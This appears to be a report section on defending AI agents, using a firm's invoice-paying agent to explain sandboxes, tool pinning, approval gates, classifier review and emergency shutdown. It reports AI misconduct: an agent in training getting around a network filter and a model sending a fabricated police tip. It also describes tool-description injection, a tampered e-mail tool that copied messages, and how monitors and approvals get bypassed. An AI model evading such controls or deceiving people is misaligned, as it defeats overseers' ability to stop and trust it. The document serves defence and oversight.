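An agent may stop working because its developer forgot to allow access to a file it needs. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes two MXC modes that help. One blocks forbidden access and records each attempt, and the other records the attempts but lets them through. The second helps show what an agent needs, but a firm shouldn't leave it on, because MXC itself then blocks nothing.

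In the June preview, Microsoft acknowledged that some of its generated policies were too permissive and promised to correct them before a wider release. It also warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Firms should look for independent tests of the released version before they rely on it for dangerous work. Exame reports that company-wide controls and separate identities for agents will follow.

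A cloud provider can start a fresh sandbox for each job. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview* describes a service that runs each session in its own virtual machine and isolates it from the network only if the customer chooses that option. Without that isolation, a program that can't reach other customers' data may still be able to send the customer's own data to an attacker.

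A sandbox's strength depends on what it shares with the host machine and which connections it permits. Ordinary containers share more with the host than virtual machines do, which makes them faster but gives agents more ways to escape. In the Hugging Face case, agents with access to an internal service for installing software still reached the internet.

Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the payment to the account ending 0327, because the agent needs a connection to the bank and the payment uses a permitted program to contact a permitted address.

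### Tools that someone has altered

Tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so anyone who can change one can give the model instructions. For example, an attacker could edit the description of a harmless currency converter to instruct the model to include the latest customer list with every request. Changing the code behind a tool is harder to notice, because the description and the model's behaviour stay the same.

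In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported such a case. An unofficial package called postmark-mcp let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service. After several harmless versions, its developer released one that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. In a policy check, the call would have looked like an ordinary request to send an e-mail.

Version pinning protects against unexpected changes. When the furniture maker approves a tool, it records the version and a hash of the code and description. The harness then loads the tool only if the current hashes match:

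H(current code) = H(approved code) and H(current description) = H(approved description)

A firm that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the harmful one. But pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to review and approve updates regularly. If a tool runs on its provider's server, the firm can pin only its description, and the provider can change the code without the firm knowing.

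A provider can sign a tool cryptographically, and the harness checks the signature before it loads the tool. This check detects imitations and changes made by anyone without the provider's key. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition along with the permissions it requires. If a new version required write permission, the change would be easy to notice.

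Signing would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the same developer published both the good versions and the bad one. A valid signature shows who released a tool and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the tool is safe, so it also makes sense to run third-party tools in a sandbox. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list both signatures and sandboxing as defences against tampered components. But a sandbox would not have helped with postmark-mcp if the tool sent the copied emails through the same mail service it needed for its normal work.

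### Why more layers may not mean more protection

The table shows how the checks would probably handle four problems. It assumes that the rules compare payments with the purchase order and the supplier record, and that origin tracking treats both as trusted.

| Problem | Fixed rules | Judge model | Origin tracking | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged e-mail gives a new account | Stop it | May stop it | Stops it | Misses it |
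| A supplier bills £840 for a £480 order | Stop it | May stop it | Stops it if the amount must come from the order | Misses it |
| Someone has changed the account in the supplier record | Miss it | Probably misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A tampered tool tries to read the payroll folder | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

The third problem defeats the fixed rules, the judge and origin tracking because all three rely on the same record. An attacker who persuades an employee to update Harlow Timber's bank details doesn't have to deceive the agent.

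The same problem affects layers that depend on models. If *A* is the event that an attack fools the agent and *B* the event that it gets past the judge, the chance that both happen is:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Suppose 10% of attacks fool the agent and 10% get past the judge. If the two are independent, only 1% of attacks get through both. But if four out of five attacks that fool the agent also get past the judge, 8% get through, and the judge adds very little protection. These figures are illustrative, but an agent and a judge that read the same e-mail are unlikely to be fully independent.

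Using a different model for the judge than for the agent may help, though the evidence is thin. In one of Hempel and colleagues' tests, a mid-sized Qwen model did as well judging its own calls as it did with a larger model from the same family judging them. The test did not include attacks written to fool the judge, where a weakness shared by the agent and the judge would matter most.

Layers can also share software. If the token handling, policy check and log all run inside the harness, a flaw like those in OpenClaw could let an attacker disable all three. A policy check on a separate server, with its own credentials, would still work. A check that draws on different information would too. For example, many British banks can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, which might expose the false account even after someone has altered the firm's own records.

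## Which actions should wait for a person, and does approval protect?

When a policy check holds the payment to the account ending 0327, the office manager has to decide whether it should go ahead. She can ring Harlow Timber and ask whether it has changed banks. But the agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a night, and she can't investigate them all. The firm therefore has to choose which actions will wait at the approval gate, and estimate roughly how often she would notice a bad one.

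### Sorting actions by their consequences

Whether an action should wait for a person depends mainly on whether the firm can undo it, how much harm it could do, whether it reaches people outside the firm, and whether it has legal effect.

An agent can usually act without approval if the firm can undo the action. Whether it can be undone depends as much on the firm's arrangements as on the action itself. Deleting an invoice does little harm if there is a backup the agent can't reach, but otherwise the loss may be permanent. Money sent to a fraudster is often gone before anyone notices, and nobody can take back a customer list once an outsider has read it.

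The possible harm depends on a call's arguments as well as the tool, since `pay_invoice` can send £480 or £48,000. Mistakes that reach outsiders are harder to correct, because a supplier may already have acted on a wrong e-mail. Actions can also have legal effects, since accepting an offer may bind the firm to a contract and deleting old invoices may breach its duty to keep tax records.

An action should wait for a person's approval if it has even one serious consequence. Renewing the document-signing subscription, for example, may cost little, but it commits the firm to a contract.

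People who work with agents seem to sort actions in a similar way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

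However, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, even though reading it changes nothing. Read-only access is therefore not always low risk, since it can cover the payroll as well as purchase orders. Two-thirds of respondents were also less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task. An agent matching invoices has no obvious reason to open the payroll folder, so a request to do so is a warning sign.

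### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a set of opinions on AI agents, which are a policy document rather than a law. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an unofficial English translation. The opinions call for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may take
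- decisions that the user must authorize
- decisions that the agent may take alone.

Users keep the right to know what the agent does on its own and to make the final decision about it. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorized.

The opinions don't assign particular actions to the classes. Geopolitechs lists payments, file deletion, e-mails to customers and loan approvals among the cases that regulators may have to settle. The translation also doesn't specify whether users can authorize a group of actions in advance or must approve each one. The difference greatly affects the office manager's workload, so the table below separates the two kinds of approval. It shows one way the furniture maker might sort its agent's actions.

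| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Possible harm | Reaches outsiders? | Legal effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with an order | Yes | Small | No | None | Agent alone |
| Ask a supplier about a price | No | Small | Yes | Usually none | Agent alone |
| Pay a matched invoice to the account on file | Rarely | Up to the payment limit | Yes | Settles a debt | User authorizes in advance |
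| Pay an account not on file | Rarely | The whole payment | Yes | The firm may still owe the supplier | User authorizes each time |
| Renew a subscription | Sometimes | Fees for the term | Yes | Creates a contract | User authorizes each time |
| Delete old invoices | Only with a backup | Lost records | No | May breach record-keeping duties | User authorizes each time |
| Raise the agent's payment limit | Yes, but not payments already made | Large | Indirectly | None by itself | User only |

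Overruling an agent's decision does little good if it comes too late. If the agent pays a fraudster at two in the morning, the office manager can overrule the decision at nine, but the money may be gone. Actions that nobody can undo should therefore generally wait for a person's approval, unless the possible harm is small.

These classes don't have to change when the model improves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The furniture maker could install a stronger model and still require approval for new bank accounts.

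### A simple rule for when to ask

Asking also has a cost, because it takes the office manager's time and may delay a payment. The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows how the considerations fit together. The agent should ask if:

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *k* is the cost of asking. The left side is the loss the firm can expect to avoid by asking. Suppose each request takes a few minutes and costs £2.

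| Payment | *p* | *L* | *c* | Expected loss avoided | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £480 to the account on file | 0.1% | £480 | 80% | £0.38 | No |
| £48,000 to the account on file | 0.1% | £48,000 | 80% | £38.40 | Yes |
| £480 to a new account | 5% | £480 | 80% | £19.20 | Yes |
| £480 to a new account, tired reviewer | 5% | £480 | 10% | £2.40 | Barely |
| £480 to a new account, very tired reviewer | 5% | £480 | 5% | £1.20 | No |

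Asking a person to approve the £480 payment to a new account stops being worthwhile when the catch rate falls below about 8.3% (£2 divided by £24).

The catch rate probably fell because the office manager was getting too many requests, so the last row doesn't show that the firm should stop asking about new accounts. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a day of £480 each, two of them to new accounts. If it asks only about those two and she catches 80% of the bad ones, the firm avoids an expected loss of £38.40 a day at a cost of £4.

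If the agent asks about all 40 payments and the catch rate drops to 10%, the firm avoids only £6.62 in losses. The requests would cost £80 if she still spent the same time on each. Even if she clicked so quickly that each cost 10p, the total would be £4, the same as for two careful checks, and the firm would be about £32 a day worse off than with those two checks. So the firm should stop asking about the other 38 payments. A firm that applied the rule to each request separately would miss this, because every extra request can lower the catch rate for the others.

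The firm will have to guess most of these numbers, and an attacker can change them. If only payments above £1,000 need approval, a fraudster will ask for £990. An expected loss also understates the danger of a payment large enough to bankrupt the firm. Where the law requires a person to decide, the agent has to ask, whatever the expected loss.

### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's own figures show that users approve nearly all permission requests. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, its programming agent. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

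A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see whether anyone refuses it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. The software vendor Hyrax reports that 143 of them, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is below the 8.3% needed to make asking about a new account worthwhile in the example.

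The testers were not protecting their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic reviewer does better than people. The office manager might also catch more than the testers did, because a payee and an amount can be easier to judge than a command. But the decline over a session is consistent with what users say about themselves.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another described skipping review when work was due in three hours. The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, so they may well pay less attention than they reported.

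However, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, though users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather build the program another way.

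Specialists call this loss of attention approval fatigue. It resembles automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions this bias. A person may also read a request carefully and still not understand it. In the same survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

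### How 15 products ask for approval

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them could ask for approval while the agent was working. Most of these asked about individual commands or tool calls. Some asked about every action by default, while others asked only when an action looked risky or would leave a sandbox.

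The amount of information shown in approval requests also varied. By default, ChatGPT's Actions and the Manus agent asked for approval with almost no context. Claude Code usually showed the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most office managers can't. More helpful displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly appeared with less common kinds of approval.

The products used several methods to reduce the number of requests:

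- Many offered an "always allow" button. This was the most common method, but each click widens the agent's permissions. Only two of the 21 systems, Cursor's administrator settings and OpenClaw, supported narrowing them again during use.
- Some approved anything inside a sandbox and asked only when the agent wanted to go beyond it. According to Anthropic, this cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. It is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.
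- Some asked for one approval of a whole plan or session. The programming agent Devin, for instance, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished changes.
- Some let users turn off approval altogether.

Wang and colleagues favour a method that estimates the risk of each action and asks a person to approve only the dangerous ones. RTBAS, an experimental system of this kind, stopped all targeted attacks in its developers' tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted the full method, though Cursor and Codex have features that come close.

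Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows, and because a reviewing model may share the agent's weaknesses. These are good reasons to consult the user on some decisions. They also treat the popularity of approval requests as evidence that human participation works better than automation, which is less convincing. An approval button is easy to build and puts much of the responsibility on the user, so companies might choose it even if it caught very few problems.

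The market has also changed since April. Automatic review is now the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans.

### What a good request shows

A request that says only "Allow `pay_invoice`?" gives the office manager almost nothing to judge. She needs the actual effect, the recipient, the amount and the evidence. For the forged e-mail, the request might look like this:

```
PAYMENT TO A NEW BANK ACCOUNT

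Amount:       £480.00
Payee:        Harlow Timber
Account:      ending 0327
On file:      ending 7714
Invoice:      2291 (amount matches the purchase order)
New account:  found only in an outside e-mail
Undo:         unlikely once the bank has sent the money
No answer:    no payment; this request expires at 17:00

[ Refuse ]   [ Hold and ring the supplier ]   [ Approve once ]
```

The two account numbers are next to each other because she has to notice the difference between them. Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the tool call and the firm's records. If the model wrote the summary, a hidden instruction could make it describe the payment as a routine bill.

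The office manager should call the number already on file and ignore any number in the e-mail. Dan Carroll of Dell Federal gave similar advice to government staff at an event that MeriTalk (2026) covered. He warned that even a familiar voice or face on a call may no longer prove who someone is.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action, and how. They also recommend letting users refuse more precisely. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusal. The office manager may want to refuse just this payment, or to forbid any payment to a new Harlow Timber account until she has spoken to the supplier. The policy check can enforce the wider refusal only if the request lets her choose it.

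### Timeouts, second approvers and proof of approval

The office manager will be asleep when the overnight agent asks about the new account. If she doesn't answer, the payment shouldn't go ahead, but the agent can process other invoices in the meantime. An approval should also expire, because the invoice may be cancelled or the order changed before the agent makes the payment. A supplier might stop deliveries over an unpaid bill, so urgent requests may need to go to a colleague.

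For large payments, the firm can require a second approver. If each approver independently catches 80% of bad requests, only 4% get past both, but if each catches 10%, 81% do. The second approver also adds little if she approves because her colleague already has. It helps if both see the original evidence and neither can see the other's answer before deciding.

The firm also needs proof that a person really approved. In the Hugging Face attack, a fellow agent's go-ahead was enough. An agent that controls the office manager's screen might even press the approval button itself. Approval should therefore come through a channel that the agent can't operate, such as an application on her phone that asks for a fingerprint. The record might be:

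```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr_0091",
  "call_id": "call_0418",
  "call_hash": "e31a...90bd",
  "display_hash": "77c2...1ef4",
  "approver": "office-manager",
  "method": "phone_passkey",
  "decision": "refused",
  "time": "2026-11-03T08:06:41Z"
}
```

The `call_hash` ties the approver's decision to the exact payment, so the agent can't get approval for one account and then pay another. The `display_hash` lets an investigator check what was on her screen. Her phone signs the record with a key that stays on the device. The signature is good evidence of who answered and what the request contained, but it can't show whether she read the request.

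### Can a person be involved at every step?

American officials disagreed about how closely people should be involved at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He favoured letting the tools do the work and report back, with narrow privileges and continuous monitoring.

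Rojas's and Phogat's positions may be closer than they sound. Rojas said current models weren't mature enough for him to give an agent his own access, so he wasn't arguing that agents are trustworthy. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve every tool call, and someone who sets the task and reviews the result is also, in a sense, in the loop.

The evidence on fatigue supports Rojas's point about workload. An official who has to approve hundreds of routine steps will probably miss a dangerous one. But a report afterwards can't replace approval when an agent is about to release law enforcement records, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

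### Alternatives to approving each action

Experienced users seem to be moving away from step-by-step approval. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that this share rises to more than 40% with experience, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to 9%. These users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A programmer at a desk can do this, but it doesn't work for an agent that pays bills overnight while nobody is watching.

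**Sampling.** A reviewer can check a random share of completed actions. Suppose the office manager checks 10% of payments and catches 80% of the errors in those she checks. She then has only an 8% chance of catching any single bad payment. But if the agent makes the same mistake on 30 invoices, her chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.08)³⁰ ≈ 92%

Sampling is therefore good for finding a repeated error, such as adding tax twice, but poor at stopping a single fraud. She can improve it by checking large or unusual payments more often.

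With **delayed execution**, the agent can schedule a payment for the following afternoon, and the office manager can cancel it before then. This gives her or the supplier time to notice a problem, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. The delay doesn't help if nobody checks the queue, because the payment then goes ahead. Requiring explicit approval is safer for a new account.

Backups and earlier versions of files let a firm reverse many mistakes, so the agent can ask for approval less often. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on both but was still cautious about deletion. The agent must not have permission to delete the backups, and someone should test that they work. Neither backups nor earlier versions can retrieve a customer file that has already gone to an outsider.

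**Automatic review.** Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether an action is safe enough to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a response to approval fatigue and a safer choice than turning off permission requests altogether. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent, the request goes to the user.

In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Its success rate didn't decline as sessions got longer. But the testers were answering a stream of routine requests, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would do better than an attentive office manager who gets two clear requests a day.

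Other tests were less favourable. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic evaluation in which the system missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, while wrongly blocking only 0.4% of ordinary traffic. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test of 128 ambiguous server administration cases, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which never went to the classifier.

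The testers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. But a person's knowledge is most useful in ambiguous cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the surroundings. The company still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

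## What does it take to stop an agent in an emergency?

Policy checks, approval gates and automatic review all let some bad actions through, so the furniture maker also needs a way to stop its agent altogether. Suppose an attacker has altered dozens of suppliers' bank details in the firm's records. The agent starts work at two in the morning and pays a bill every two minutes. Each payment passes the policy check because the account matches the record. The bank notices something odd and rings the office manager, who logs in to the server and ends the agent's process.

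The payments may continue even after the main agent is stopped. The two sub-agents it started to help with a backlog run as separate processes. A scheduler will launch the main agent again at four. Anyone with a copy of the agent's last token can use it for up to ten minutes. The bank has accepted several payment instructions that it hasn't yet carried out. A forgotten test copy of the agent on another server has the same list of invoices and its own key.

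Larger systems have the same problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services.

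Stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough in an emergency. In guidance published in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, according to Gulf News. The NCSC also recommends limiting agents to the resources their tasks need, using several layers of protection, and watching for attempts to gain wider access.

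A company that shuts down its own AI service doesn't stop copies of the model that other people run. The furniture maker can't stop those copies either, but it can make sure none of them still has access to its accounts.

### A full shutdown, in order

One switch should trigger the first four steps below, and it should run on a separate system from the harness.

1. Block new tool calls. The policy check refuses every call from the agent and from anything it started. This is quick, and easy to reverse if the alarm was false.
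2. Cut access to the model. The harness can no longer get a next step, though a script that the agent has already launched doesn't need one.
3. Revoke credentials. The authorization server stops issuing tokens to the agent and cancels the office manager's recorded consent. A payment service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will still accept an existing token until it expires, so it should also check a list of revoked tokens.
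4. Close network routes. This stops scripts on the firm's server from sending anything out. Staff should keep a separate route for the investigation.
5. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The task number in the log helps to find them. The firm also has to prevent the scheduler from launching them again.
6. Deal with actions under way. Someone has to find out which payments the bank has completed, which are pending and which it can still cancel.
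7. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs and the state of the server before anyone cleans it up. The earlier steps should therefore suspend the server, not delete it.
8. Repair. The firm restores the correct bank details, replaces anything the agent or the attacker may have altered, and checks that the problem is gone before restarting.

The third step can be slow when an agent stores keys from outside companies. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security company, about a leak at the programming service OpenCode in October 2026. The leak exposed some users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only the company that issued a key could revoke it, and the account holder who had to request this might not know about the leak. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night.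 A firm should therefore keep a list of every key its agent holds and how to cancel each one at any hour.

The sixth step needs someone who understands the business. If the accounts already show an invoice as paid and the bank then cancels the payment, the firm may never pay the real supplier. Stopping the agent also doesn't correct customer records it has already changed.

### Evidence, repair and restart

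On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published detailed advice on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to firms that use such agents. The table summarises its ten practices, with examples from the account in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

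| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Use infrastructure only once; restrict ways for an agent to relaunch itself; hold drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and securing the monitors | Place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Stop the affected run automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials the agent accessed |
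| Recover | Containment checks before a restart | Rebuild from verified copies; test the shutdown mechanism |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Notify organisations whose systems the agent exploited on the way to its target |

NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the operators' controls. The agencies also want shutdown policies to cover cases where controls fail, or where monitors are down or show signs of tampering, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. This is sensible because an agent that nobody can observe may already be doing harm.

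The evidence to keep includes the model, its environment, network logs, and the tool calls that the controls rejected. If investigators use AI to analyse this material, the agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Before a restart, operators should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. They should also record who accepted the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reward the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to hide it.

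The guide covers "SI control incidents", the agencies' term for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.) The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies count those as instructed. The BeyondTrust article objects that nobody may know the cause during an incident. The cause matters for later reporting, but not much in the first few minutes, because the office manager needs the same switch either way.

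In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, makes the more practical criticism that the guide lists four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but omits the identities and tokens an agent uses to act on other companies' services. The agencies recommend revoking credentials, but a firm that monitors only those four layers might not know which ones to revoke.

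After a shutdown, operators can restore an agent's access in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The furniture maker could similarly let its agent match invoices for a week before allowing it to pay them again.

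### How much an agent can do before it stops

A firm's exposure is roughly the number of actions the agent can take before the shutdown works:

*E* = (*D* + *C* + *S*) × *r*

*D* is the time it takes to detect the problem, *C* the time to decide what to do, *S* the time for the stop order to reach everything it has to stop, and *r* the rate of actions. Suppose the bank rings after 15 minutes, the office manager takes 30 minutes to decide, and the agent's tokens work for another 10. At one payment every two minutes, the exposure is:

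(15 + 30 + 10) × 0.5 = 27.5 payments

At £480 each, that comes to £13,200. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Change | Minutes until stopped | Payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 27.5 | £13,200 |
| The stop order takes 35 seconds to spread | 45.6 | 22.8 | £10,940 |
| Software decides at once | 25 | 12.5 | £6,000 |
| Both of these | 15.6 | 7.8 | £3,740 |
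| A limit of ten payments an hour, and no other change | 55 | 9.2 | £4,400 |

Making the switch faster helps least in this example. The limit on payments does nearly as well as the two improvements together, and it works even if the alert never comes. With the limit, forty payments would take four hours instead of 80 minutes, which hardly matters overnight.

The rate is easy to underestimate because one request can lead to many actions. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from roughly 132,000 requests to programming agents over four weeks, nearly ten per request. The formula also gives every action the same weight. A single call could send the whole customer list to an outsider before any shutdown took effect, so such a call needs approval before it runs.

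Detection can take much longer than 15 minutes. According to TechRadar's article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It estimates that the monitoring behind these alerts uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. But 30 minutes is a long time for a fast agent. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove most of the decision time but would also stop legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

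### What OpenAI's Control Room stops

OpenAI announced such a system, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works. Before an experiment starts, its code must get a job number from Control Room. The code sends this number with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if the job has been stopped. An engineer can stop a job, and in serious cases OpenAI's monitoring model can do so without waiting for a person.

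OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their experiments, whereas the company has only a few kinds of engine. A bug in an experiment therefore can't prevent the stop. Because the volume of requests is very large, the engines cache recent permissions, which can delay a stop by up to 35 seconds. OpenAI hopes to eliminate this delay.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they cover only *S* in the formula. A case from September shows how much the time before the order can matter. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that an agent in training got around OpenAI's network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment. If the monitor had ordered a stop when it sent the alert, Control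 Room could have ended the agent's access to the model in under 16 minutes, nearly all of it detection time.

Control Room carries out only the second step of a full shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the experiment's process may continue after it loses access to the model. If the model's last reply launched a long script, the script could keep running with whatever credentials it had. OpenAI would need other controls to stop it.

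If Control Room fails, the engines reject all research requests until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. OpenAI also searches its infrastructure for engines started without the check. At the time of the announcement, the system covered all experiments on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to add the rest of its research within days. The system doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models customers use through OpenAI's API, for which OpenAI says it has separate mechanisms.

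No independent body has published a test of Control Room. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system to stop an agent or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design looks sound, but outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and they might find some in Control Room too.

### What CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch stops

Firms that use agents can't install Control Room, but several security companies sell similar products. In November 2026 CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch, which lets an administrator stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and cut off its access to the company network. The product records each action in an audit trail.

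CrowdStrike's second announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026) says the product ends agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point through which a firm routes its AI traffic, and the endpoint is the machine where the agent runs. CrowdStrike points out that tools that monitor only the network can't detect an agent that uses a model stored on the same machine. The first version may therefore have trouble ending such an agent, though cutting its network access would still limit the harm.

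The functions CrowdStrike lists don't include revoking keys at outside services or recalling payments, which are among the most important steps for the furniture maker's cloud agent. A rival product from Straiker can revoke an agent's access to tools, programming interfaces and data, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argued that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the exposure calculation supports it.

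### Offline devices and harmful halts

A stop order can't reach a device that is offline. Suppose the furniture maker's delivery driver has a tablet with an agent that runs on a small local model, and the van has no signal. Cutting access to a cloud model would not stop the agent.

The usual remedy is to make permission expire. The tablet might receive permission to act for one hour, and the operating system would block the agent's tools after that unless the tablet had renewed it. *S* is then at most one hour. A shorter period reduces the exposure but interrupts useful work more often on roads with poor reception. The agent must not be able to change the tablet's clock. When the tablet reconnects, the firm's server should check for a stop order before it accepts anything the agent prepared while offline.

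Stopping some agents could cause harm. Suppose the firm dries its own timber, and another agent adjusts the heat in the kiln. If a shutdown cut off that agent while the heater was on full, the heat could ruin the wood or start a fire. The shutdown has to hand control to something simpler, such as a thermostat that keeps a safe temperature or a person who turns the kiln down by hand. Failing closed suits OpenAI's experiments because they can be delayed, but it would be a poor rule for this kiln unless it meant switching control to the thermostat.

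Operators of power and water systems plan for a similar problem. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that CISA urges them to practise isolating their systems while keeping a minimum of essential services running. Being able to stop one agent at a time also helps. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

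### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any system. Homeland Security Newswire argues that agents should have no access to real systems until they have passed such a drill, and that the drill must include agents working as a team. If the furniture maker stops one sub-agent, another may take over its unfinished invoices.

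The firm could run the drill with a dummy bank service, two sub-agents, a scheduled job and several payments in the queue. Someone would give the stop order without warning. A pass might require all of the following:

- Within a minute, every tool call from every agent fails.
- The bank service refuses a copied token and a stored key.
- Nothing starts again when the scheduler next runs.
- Staff can account for every payment, whether the bank sent it, cancelled it or still holds it.
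- The log is complete and agrees with the bank service's own records.
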